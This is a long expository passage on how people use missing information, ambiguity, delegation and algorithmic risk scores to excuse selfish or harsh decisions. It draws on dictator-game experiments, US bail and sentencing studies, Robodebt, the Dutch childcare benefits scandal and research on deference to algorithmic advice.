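Someone may leave the button unpressed without trying to avoid the information. She may be in a hurry, or may not have understood that the recipient's payoff could vary. She may also intend to take the $6 whatever the button reveals, which makes the information useless to her. Students in Skitka's flight task missed gauges that were in plain view, though they had no selfish reason to miss them.

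Researchers usually tried to allow for this by subtracting the share of people who chose selfishly when they had the information from the share who avoided it. In the original experiment, those shares were 26 and 44 percent. If the 26 percent had no use for the information, the remaining 18 percent would be people who wanted an excuse.

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, show that this subtraction can go wrong in either direction. It can miss selfish people who avoid the information for the sake of their image. It can also count people as making excuses when they would have been fair but avoided the information from laziness, inattention or confusion, and this mistake remains even if those people then choose selfishly.

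Exley and Kessler therefore added control conditions that changed the classic game as little as possible but removed any effect on a person's image. If people avoid information only to protect their image, they should stop avoiding it in these conditions. Across 6,421 participants, image concerns explained some of the avoidance, but substantially less than one might have expected. In the first version of the paper, with 4,626 participants, they estimated that 66 to 81 percent of the avoidance remained without image concerns.

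The reasons they found for the rest include inattention, confusion and laziness, but also a wish to avoid bad news or trading one person's money against another's. People are still somewhat to blame for the last two. A dictator who would rather not weigh her dollar against the recipient's four is avoiding a decision that is hers to make, even if she isn't thinking about how she looks.

According to Grossman and Hua, far fewer people remain ignorant when they have to choose actively between looking and not looking, and fewer still when the screen reveals the payoffs unless they opt out. Inattention could explain that, but other evidence suggests that people use ignorance as an excuse. They readily overcome a default of ignorance when it no longer helps them justify a selfish choice, and simple inattention should not depend on whether the information is inconvenient. In some experiments people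 also stayed ignorant when it cost them money, which laziness cannot easily explain.

The meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues adds weaker evidence. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who learned them without asking. Shaul Shalvi, one of the researchers, took this as evidence that some people are generous only to keep a good image of themselves, and avoid the information when they can. But the gap could also arise if plainly selfish people choose not to look, which would leave fewer of them in the first group. Big Think noted that the analysis could not rule out inattention.

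Each explanation probably applies to some people, and sometimes both apply to the same person. Counting everyone who doesn't look therefore overstates how many people are making excuses, perhaps by a lot.

### Convenient readings of uncertain facts

A dictator who clicks the button can no longer claim not to know. Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, studied an excuse that doesn't depend on avoiding information.

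Their dictators chose between a fairly even split and an unfair option that was less generous and left the recipient's payment to a lottery. Some dictators knew that the recipient had a one-in-two chance of winning. For others the lottery was ambiguous, meaning they did not know the odds. It was like drawing from a bag of red and blue balls in an unknown mixture.

Haisley and Weber found that dictators chose the unfair option more often when the recipient's lottery was ambiguous than when its odds were known. People ordinarily prefer known odds, so a dictator with this preference should think the ambiguous lottery worse for the recipient and choose the unfair option less often. Instead, the dictators overestimated how much the recipient could expect to get from the ambiguous lottery.

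An earlier version of the paper, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (2005), reports two further tests. Paying dictators for accurate estimates did not remove the bias, which suggests that their estimates were sincere. The bias and the extra unfairness both disappeared when dictators were held to the attitude towards ambiguity they had before they had any reason to like it. Ambiguity therefore made people more selfish only when they could form their opinion of the lottery at a time when a high opinion was useful to them.

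This is good evidence of a self-serving belief, because the belief changed with the motive while the information about the lottery stayed the same. Confusion doesn't explain the result well, since confused people should be as likely to underestimate the recipient's chances as to overestimate them.

However, people may not need ambiguity to excuse selfish choices. In a later experiment, Marie Claire Villeval and her co-authors made the costs or the benefits of a donation ambiguous. People used this as an excuse to give less, especially when the costs were ambiguous, but they used risks with known odds as an excuse to a similar extent.

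Exley's study shows how people can use exact probabilities as an excuse. She first asked 100 Stanford students how large a donation to the American Red Cross they valued as much as $10 for themselves. The median answer was $16. She then offered them lotteries and asked how much guaranteed money each one was worth to them.

Students discounted a risky donation four times as much when the risk could justify keeping money for themselves. The donation was a lottery that paid the Red Cross with a probability of 95 percent and otherwise paid nothing. When the alternative was certain money for the Red Cross, students on average valued the lottery at 8 percent less than the sure prize, or about $14.70 for a $16 prize. When the alternative was certain money for themselves, they valued it at 32 percent less. A student with the median answer valued a sure $16 for the Red Cross as much as $10 for herself,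 so at the average discount she would give up the $16 lottery for about $6.80. If she had treated the risk the same way both times, she would have held out for about $9.20.

When students did not have to choose between themselves and the Red Cross, they cut the value of a lottery by about half if it had a 50 percent chance of paying nothing, whether they or the charity stood to win. When they did have to choose, they cut the value of the charity's lotteries by 60 percent and of their own by 40 percent. Distrust of the Red Cross might explain why they valued its lotteries less, but not why they valued their own more.

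Exley's main results come from 57 students. She excluded 42 who always preferred $10 for themselves, even to $30 for the charity, because she could not find the amount at which they would be indifferent. The effect was larger when she included them. She found the same pattern among 44 other students who chose between money for themselves and money for another participant instead of a charity.

### Not knowing and interpreting

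Exley also gave her students the hidden-payoff game, and those who used risk as an excuse were more likely to use ignorance as one too. But she distinguishes the two excuses, since a student who takes $7 for herself over the Red Cross's lottery knows that she is putting her own payoff first, while a dictator who doesn't press the button avoids finding out whether she is being selfish.

In the hidden-payoff game, people excuse a selfish choice by pointing to what they don't know. The dictator can say that A might have been best for both of them, which is true as far as she knows. In the ambiguous lottery, people rely on how they interpret what they do know. Haisley and Weber's dictators had all the available information, but it supported more than one opinion of the recipient's chances. Exley's students knew the exact odds, so they could vary only how much those odds mattered to them.

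The two excuses need different remedies, as do the benefits office's vague manual and secret model. In Haisley and Weber's experiment, asking people to commit to a reading before they had a stake in it removed the excuse of vagueness, but it would not lead anyone to press a button to reveal hidden information. Later experiments with AI test vague instructions and hidden workings separately for the same reason.

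The excuses can also combine, since a person who doesn't know how reliable something is remains free to believe that it is reliable. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical paper that classifies these experiments, observes that people can maintain a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it.

Dana and colleagues' dictators could press a button to find out, for free, what the recipient would get. Without the button, a dictator could not have known which choice would help the recipient, and even a generous one could reasonably have taken the $6. So the game is a good model of an official who ignores an explanation on her screen, but a poor model of one whose supplier refuses to provide an explanation.

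### Having someone else decide

People who know all the facts and interpret them fairly can still have someone else make the selfish choice. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

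Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, summarise the explanation as diffusion of responsibility. The principal feels less responsible because she did not set the amount, and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. Repeated hiring probably made this easier, since a principal could rehire an agent who shared little without ever asking him to do so.

Bartling and Fischbacher studied whom the victims of a selfish choice blame when that choice can be delegated. They formed groups of four, made up of a dictator, a potential delegate and two receivers. The dictator could choose between a fair division, with 5 points each, and an unfair one, with 9 points each for the dictator and the delegate and 1 point for each receiver, or hand the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others,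 divided as that receiver liked. Points were worth money, and the deductions measured how much the receiver blamed each player.

Dictators who chose the unfair division themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the delegate chose it, they lost only 1.31, while the delegate lost 3.96. The unfair division gave the dictator and the delegate four extra points each, so they had the same incentive, and the dictator could guess that a delegate might well choose it.

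Many dictators took advantage of this. When receivers could punish, 56 percent of dictators delegated, compared with 17 percent when receivers could not punish anyone. Delegating also earned dictators the most, an expected 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. When another set of participants played ten rounds with changing partners, the share who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five. Even with experience, receivers went on punishing mainly the delegates.

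In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, when receivers could punish, delegation changed who got the blame but hardly changed what the receivers got. The unfair division was the outcome in 38 percent of groups when the dictator had to choose and 39 percent when the dictator could delegate. When nobody could punish, the share was 65 percent without delegation and 80 percent with it, but each version had only about 35 groups, so this difference may be chance. Hamman and colleagues may have found a stronger effect because their dictators could choose their agents, while Bartling and Fischbacher's had to take the delegate they were given, and 60 percent of those delegates chose fairly when receivers could punish them.

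The experiment is better evidence of how people assign blame than of how responsible they feel, since nobody reported how responsible they felt. However, a few dictators, only about six, delegated even when nobody could punish them. They gave up control and could not earn more by it, so they may have wanted to spare their own conscience.

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed measuring the blame each player deserves by how much her move raised the probability of the unfair result. Based on people's actual choices, that probability was 39 percent before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40 percent, because 40 percent of delegates chose unfairly, and the delegate's unfair choice raised it to 100 percent. The dictator caused about one point of the 61-point rise, so she should bear around 2 percent of the blame.

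The receivers were less forgiving, and the dictator received about a quarter of the punishment that fell on the two of them, perhaps because she could have guaranteed the fair division but chose not to. Even so, the measure predicted how punishment varied across versions of the game better than measures based on outcomes or intentions.

In another version, the dictator could leave the choice to a computerised die, which produced the unfair division 40 percent of the time. Dictators who did this and got the unfair result lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for those who chose it themselves. Part of this reduction is reasonable, since they had taken only a 40 percent risk of an unfair result. But delegating to a person carried the same risk in practice, although participants had to guess at it, and there the dictator lost only 1.31 points. This further reduction depended on having someone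 else to punish.

An intermediary with no real power can attract blame by having a choice to make. Oexl and Grossman (2013) gave an intermediary a choice between two unfair outcomes. Receivers punished this intermediary more than they punished one who stood by while the dictator chose directly. The extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary only triggered a random draw.

Blame-shifting can also backfire when people notice it. Garofalo and a co-author had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce the division to the receivers. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for unfair divisions if the spokesperson announced them. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision-makers gave reasons, and the receivers seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to dodge responsibility.

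## 2013 to 2024: risk scores in courts and welfare offices

More and more judges and benefits officials had a risk score to consult when deciding who went to jail or who lost an income. A score can protect an official if people blame the score or its designers for the decision, much as a delegate protected the dictators in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. The best evidence comes from American courts, whose records show what judges did in many thousands of cases before and after they began receiving scores or recommendations.

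### How a score reaches a judge

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial on his promise to return, add conditions such as a curfew, demand money bail or keep him in jail. By law, she is supposed to choose the least restrictive terms that will bring him back to court and protect the public. Court staff told Esthappan (2024, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*) that these hearings last between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, and most often about five. By 2022, eleven states used risk assessment tools in all their pretrial courts, as did 228 counties in other states.

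Most of these tools are simple. Developers take a large set of past cases, find which facts were associated with rearrest or a missed court date, and give each fact a number of points. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes Kentucky's tool in detail. It was a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about the defendant's criminal history, with others about the current charge or whether the defendant had a verified address. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

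Within 24 hours of the booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge to describe the case. The officer could mention the defendant's risk level, but not the points. A defendant with 13 points therefore got the same level as one with 6, but a different level from one with 14. The level also came without a probability, so a judge who heard "moderate" knew that the defendant was a worse risk than a "low" one, but not how likely either was to miss court.

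Kentucky's judges could in principle find out how officers added up the points. Other courts buy commercial tools whose owners keep the formulas secret. The best known, COMPAS, has access to 136 pieces of information about a defendant.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis objected to that secrecy. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged him in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, said he had only driven the car afterwards, and pleaded to lesser charges of taking a car without the owner's consent and fleeing an officer. A report prepared for the sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk. The judge mentioned the scores among his reasons for sentencing Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula he was not allowed to see, that the scores described groups of people and not him, and that COMPAS took his gender into account.

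In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, judges may use a score to identify prison-bound offenders who could safely go elsewhere, to assess whether someone can live under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether a person goes to prison or for how long. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the justices also required written warnings about the tool's limitations to accompany the scores. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurrence that a judge who considers such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

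The trial judge had said at a later hearing that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, the score did not affect the sentence and only gave him another reason to cite for a decision he had reached on other grounds. The ruling does little to prevent this, because a judge can attach the warnings, call the score one factor among many, explain the rest of her reasoning, and still cite the score if anyone complains. Readers of the record can see what she wrote about the score but not how much weight she gave it.

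### A recommendation that contained no new information

To find out how much weight judges give to a decision aid, researchers look for times when something about the aid changed and little else did, as happened in Kentucky. On 8 June 2011 a new law there made the risk level a compulsory part of the bail decision and recommended that judges not demand money from defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

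Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, published the first study of this law in 2018, using records of more than a million cases. She found that judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial releases rose only a little, and more defendants then missed court or committed crimes before trial. Judges also returned to their old habits. Esthappan summarises her finding as a sharp rise in use of the tool, then an equally sharp fall as bureaucratic support for it waned. Most judges did not value the score enough to keep using it once the pressure to do so eased. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them.

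The 2011 law introduced several changes at once, and Albright set out to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Officers calculated the risk level in the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, so the level was as informative before the law as after it. The recommendation followed mechanically from the level, which judges already had, so it should have had no effect if they used it only to learn about defendants.

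The law had a large effect across about 131,000 cases. Before it, judges released about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money. Afterwards this share rose by 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Judges still demanded money in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points. Before the law, those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without paying. This gap came from their better label and from a difference in criminal records, since defendants with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. This increase of 6.2 percentage points is large, given that judges released only 16 percent of defendants just above the line without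 requiring payment.

The law had also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level. If some judges had never heard it before, part of the 6.2 points could be an ordinary response to new information. To estimate that part, Albright compared cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. The effect of the low label was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been hearing the level in about 80 percent of cases. Correcting for the other 20 percent leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

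People arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors are an even clearer case. Any judge could tell that they were low risk, so the label gave judges no new information. Before the law, judges released about 66 percent of them without money bail, and afterwards that share rose by 14 to 15 percentage points.

### The judge's blame calculation

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for lenient mistakes. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. When she detains someone who would have come back to court without trouble, nobody can prove it. Blame therefore falls almost entirely on errors of leniency, and a judge who wants to avoid it will detain too many people. But if the legislature told her to release the defendant, it shares the blame.

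In an example with invented numbers, releasing a defendant carries a 10 percent chance of a failure that would bring the judge 100 units of blame, so the expected blame is 10 units. Detaining him carries a burden equal to 8 units, from crowded cells and an uneasy conscience, so she detains him. If the legislature then recommends release, and this cuts the blame for a failure to 60 units, the expected blame falls to 6 and she releases him. She has learned nothing new about the defendant, but her threshold for detention has risen from an 8 percent chance of failure to just over 13 percent.

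Whether this is an improvement depends on how her blame compared with the real harm. If the failure would do 60 units of damage to the public, and the other 40 units of her blame were headlines and lost votes, then the judge had been keeping a man in jail to protect herself, and shifting the blame corrected a bias. But if the real harm was 100, the recommendation has led her to take risks with other people's safety that she would not have taken if the blame had stayed with her.

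A recommendation to detain can instead increase the penalty for releasing a defendant who then fails. A similar penalty led the benefits caseworker to stop payments she would otherwise have continued. Albright mentions a real case in which a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

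The Kentucky figures are consistent with this account but do not prove it. A judge with no fear of blame might also have responded to the recommendation, because she thought elected legislators were entitled to say when money bail was appropriate, or because agreeing was slightly less trouble than giving a reason. Nobody in Kentucky changed the judges' exposure to blame while keeping the recommendation the same, so the effect of blame cannot be isolated.

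Elections can help show whether judges use a risk score to avoid blame, since the score is as informative in the month before a vote as in the month after, but a visible mistake hurts a judge more before the vote. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Shortly afterwards they went back to normal, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Fear of blame clearly mattered. It is less clear that the judges needed the algorithm, because a judge who became harsher before an election would also agree more often with recommendations to detain. More agreement with recommendations to release would have been better evidence that judges were using the score to protect themselves from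 blame.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's judges use risk scores when they sentence people. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, legislators wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission studied 1,500 past offenders and built a score that predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years. Age, gender, employment, marital status and earlier convictions counted towards the score.

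From July 2002, the judge's cover sheet had a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which a probation officer or prosecutor ticked if the score was low enough. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation, and the exact score was on the later pages.

Recommendations for diversion based on the risk score influenced sentences. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just on either side of the cut-off, who were almost equally risky. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. Among nonviolent offenders overall, the amount of incarceration did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending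 fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

Part of the reason is that youth raises the score, because it is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. After the state introduced the tool, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail, relative to older ones. That increase would have been 15 points if judges had fully followed the tool. In the version of their article published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

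These judges overrode the tool for a reason they could have defended in public, rather than following it blindly or hiding behind it. But discretion also allowed for worse reasons. Judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool.

Many of the judges did not know what was in the score. In a survey of Virginia judges, only 29 percent said they were very familiar with their risk tool, and 22 percent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. Stevenson and another legal scholar, Christopher Slobogin, drew attention to the survey, which the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) also cites. The state published the formula, so the judges could have looked it up, much as players in the dictator games could have clicked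 the button. In both cases, it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who doesn't look wants an excuse. A judge with a long list of cases may not have got round to reading the worksheet.

### The sentences that fell

The strongest sign that risk scores gave Virginia judges cover comes from a tool that legislators meant to make sentences longer. From July 2001, judges sentencing people for rape or sexual assault received a separate risk score, based on data from 579 past offenders. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50, 100 or 300 percent, depending on how high it was, and a low score left the recommendation unchanged.

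Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, found that sentences rose for sexual assault but fell for rape. They attribute the difference to the lower limit, which the state had also raised for sexual assault, making leniency harder. But that doesn't explain why sentences for rape fell, since no part of the new policy recommended shorter ones.

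In their earlier paper, Stevenson and Doleac had named a possible answer the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whose crimes featured in American political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Many of the judges they interviewed said that judges face larger consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. A low score works as a second opinion, because if the offender commits another crime, the judge can say that the assessment had not singled him out as dangerous. Some judges may have long wanted to give shorter sentences but felt able to do so only with this protection.

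A competing explanation is that the scores convinced judges these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac find this less satisfying, because the score only ranks offenders against one another and doesn't estimate their probability of reoffending, so it gave judges no reason to think better of the whole group. Low scores could have improved their view of particular offenders, but then high scores should have lengthened other sentences by as much.

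The Virginia evidence calls for some caution for two reasons. Sex offenders make up only about 3 percent of the state's felony sentences, and the person using the risk score to deflect blame may often be the prosecutor rather than the judge. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, many of which include an agreed sentence, and the worksheets are available during plea negotiations. Virginia's chief prosecutors stand for election every four years, while the legislature appoints the judges, so a prosecutor who offers a rapist a shorter sentence has at least as much need as a judge for a score that supports the decision.

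### What judges admit

Court records can't show what a judge was thinking. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts. The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average. Esthappan also observed one of the courts for 50 hours. The judges' names are pseudonyms.

The judges described using scores as evidence, to save time and for protection, sometimes all in the same court. Judge Williams treated scores as evidence, paying attention only to very high or very low ones because a middling one gave her little information. Judge Brown preferred to find out what lay behind a high score, but went straight to the number when he had no time to read the file. Judge Hall was the most frank about using scores for protection. When a victim wanted a defendant locked up and he disagreed, he said, "we'll use it as a justification",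 and he would tell the court that the risk assessment guided him.

Several judges were afraid of the press. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched opened with the judge announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided the day's decisions. When a judge wanted to depart from the score, she said she was doing so "despite" the score and gave a brief reason.

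Judge Garcia overrode risk scores both to release defendants and to detain them. She dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine because it came from a long criminal record. She also worried that the tool did not account for weapons. Months after the interview, Esthappan saw her interrupt a public defender who was citing his client's low score. The client faced a felony charge involving a gun with an extended magazine, and she ordered him detained.

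Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions, but the clearest admission, Judge Hall's, concerned a lenient one. This makes sense because judges told Esthappan that they feared criticism for releasing people and saw no comparable penalty for detaining them. A judge can therefore ignore the score when she detains a low-risk defendant, but needs it to protect herself from blame when she releases someone.

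Judges have little reason to invent such an admission, so it is good evidence that some use scores in this way. It is poor evidence of how often they do, because the judges chose whether to take part. It is also poor evidence of how many decisions would have been different without a score, since Judge Hall might have released the same people and accepted the criticism.

### Agency laundering and Robodebt

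In the courts, the person who relies on the score is usually the person who signs the order. In welfare agencies, ministers and senior managers design a system that other people operate, and the idea of agency laundering should be most useful there. For Rubel and colleagues, laundering depends on whether a responsible person used the process to obscure her own part. A minister who openly says that she chose a harsh or unlawful policy is therefore not laundering. Laundering can also occur when the decision was within the person's rights, as it may have been for the department chair with her committee.

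From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. Welfare recipients declared their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on what they had earned. The scheme's software took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often as a total for a whole year, spread it evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the recipients' declarations.

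A woman might have claimed benefits while out of work for half the year, then earned A$26,000 in the other half. The software assigned A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing, so she appeared to have made 13 false declarations. If she did not respond, or could not find old payslips to prove otherwise, the department treated the average as her actual income and demanded the money back. Before the scheme, officers had generally checked such discrepancies by hand, for instance by asking the employer for pay records.

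In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was invalid. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In July 2023 a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income like this was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year left out this advice, and the commission found that the minister, Scott Morrison, later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding. The commission also found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the scheme's legal basis during the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of complaints.

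Much of this was plainly policy. Ministers announced that they would recover overpayments, counted the expected savings in the budget, and publicly defended the scheme when complaints came in. People decided to make recipients disprove a debt and to remove officers from the checking, and no minister claimed that a computer had made those decisions.

As complaints grew, officials maintained that the department was assessing income as it always had. In fact, it had begun treating a rough check, which used to prompt an officer's enquiries, as sufficient proof of a debt. Calling the process routine obscured this change and came close to the definition of laundering. But the concealment did not depend on automation, since officials could have given the same false assurances about clerks with calculators. Automation mattered because it let the department send letters on a scale no clerks could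 have managed. It also left nobody who had looked at the woman's file and could be asked why the debt was raised, so a call-centre worker who told her that the system had raised it was telling the truth.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs. From 2013 to 2019 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications, and its staff examined those with the highest risk scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using Dutch nationality as one of the model's indicators was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff received no information about why a score was high, whereas the Virginia judges could read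 the worksheet.

The score determined only which parents came under scrutiny. The authority then reclaimed a whole year's benefit for small failings, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. It also pursued all the customers of childcare agencies that it suspected of fraud. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed parliament for passing a strict law and the administrative courts for upholding its harshest reading. The government resigned the following month.

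Officials did shift responsibility, but mostly onto the law, which they said required them to reclaim everything. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading for years, then ruled in October 2019 that the law left room for proportionality. The authority had kept to the interpretation that suited a hard line on fraud, though the courts' support made it easier to defend than most convenient readings. The committee also criticised officials for keeping information from parents and from parliament. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

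It is harder to argue that officials used the model to shift responsibility. It made selection by nationality look like a technical matter inside the authority, and may have spared some staff from thinking about it. But outsiders knew little about the model before the investigations, so it could hardly have distracted the public from the people who ran it. The Dutch case is better evidence of the harm done by a hidden score than of officials using one as an excuse. European law later addressed when such a score counts as a decision in itself.

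### Call screeners who overrode the score

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, dealt with a faulty score much better. When someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator, using a tool that estimates the risk from records about the family. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of the inputs about the family's history with child welfare, so screeners saw wrong scores without being told.

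De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether the screeners would notice wrong scores. The screeners' decisions changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials will accept any number that saves them effort or gives them an excuse. Laboratory experiments with civil servants have since tested the same idea under more controlled conditions.

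*The State of AI Ethics Report* (2020) suggests that this was probably because the county's workers had access to the correct information in its data systems and enough autonomy to act on it. Skitka's students were in the same position in the written scenarios, and they judged fairly when they could see both the computer's advice and the contrary evidence. By contrast, the staff who examined Dutch benefit applications had a score with no explanation, and Judge Brown had a file but no time to read it.

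The requirement for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged overrides by making them more trouble. But it may also have encouraged them, because a screener who leaves a family alone against the tool's recommendation can share the blame with her supervisor if the child comes to harm. A Kentucky judge who released a high-risk defendant had only a pretrial officer on the phone, who could not approve the decision or share the blame for it.

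## 2015 to 2026: when people follow advice from algorithms and AI

Records from courts and agencies show what an official decided after seeing a score, but rarely what she would have decided without it or whether she would have taken the same advice from a colleague. Experimenters can find out both, because they choose what the advice is, how good it is and who appears to have given it. From about 2015, psychologists and economists ran many such experiments. Early ones used statistical forecasts. Later ones used language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, which can produce a fluent argument for any recommendation.

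### Measuring deference

In a common design, participants make an estimate, see some advice and then make a final estimate. Researchers calculate how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the benefits caseworker puts the chance of fraud in a file at 40 percent, the system's estimate is 60 percent, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the system's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the system, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. If she and the system were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, she would do best to average the two estimates, a weight of about 0.5.

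The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give extreme results when the two are close. If the system's figure had been 42 and she had settled on 45, the weight would be 2.5. Researchers usually drop such cases or cap the weight.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often people who first disagreed with the system switched to its answer. Suppose a caseworker reviews 200 files, disagrees with the system on 50 of them at first, and changes her mind on 20. Her switch rate is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent. Her final decisions match the system's on 170 files, or 85 percent, but 150 of those matched from the start, so an agency that reports only the 85 percent has not measured how much she defers to the system.

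Asking people for their own estimate before showing them advice may itself make them more independent. TIME (2026) described research in which people with enough time did worse when they used AI early in a task, partly because they remembered less and anchored on the model's first framing. Those who used it after thinking the problem through engaged more with opposing views. Experiments that ask for an estimate first have everyone consider the problem before seeing the advice. Officials usually open a file with the score already on the screen, so these experiments may understate how much officials defer to it.

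The weight a caseworker gives the score doesn't alone show whether she followed it as evidence, to save effort or to shift responsibility for her decision. One way to find out is to reverse the advice. Someone who honestly trusts it, or wants to save effort, will follow it whatever it recommends, while someone who wants to shift responsibility should follow it more when it recommends what she already wanted to do.

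### Aversion, appreciation and moral decisions

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion". Their participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, for example about how well MBA students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

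Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Using a measure called weight of advice, they found that people moved further towards an estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from another person. The tasks ranged from guessing someone's weight to predicting romantic matches. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting experience.

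The two findings are compatible. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) point out in *Zombies in the Loop* that the studies differed in whether people saw the algorithm err before they took its advice. Logg and her co-authors noted that Dietvorst's participants also favoured the algorithm until they had seen its mistakes. So people tend to start with a good opinion of an algorithm, then lose more confidence in it after errors than they would in a person.

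Officials often get no feedback, or only one kind. Judges, for example, learn of mistaken releases but not of mistaken detentions. A judge who responds as Dietvorst's participants did will lose trust in a tool's recommendations to release people but keep trusting its recommendations to detain them, even if both are equally accurate.

In 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found across nine studies that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. This was partly because people thought machines cannot fully think or feel. The aversion was hard to remove entirely, but limiting machines to giving advice was one of the more promising ways to reduce it.

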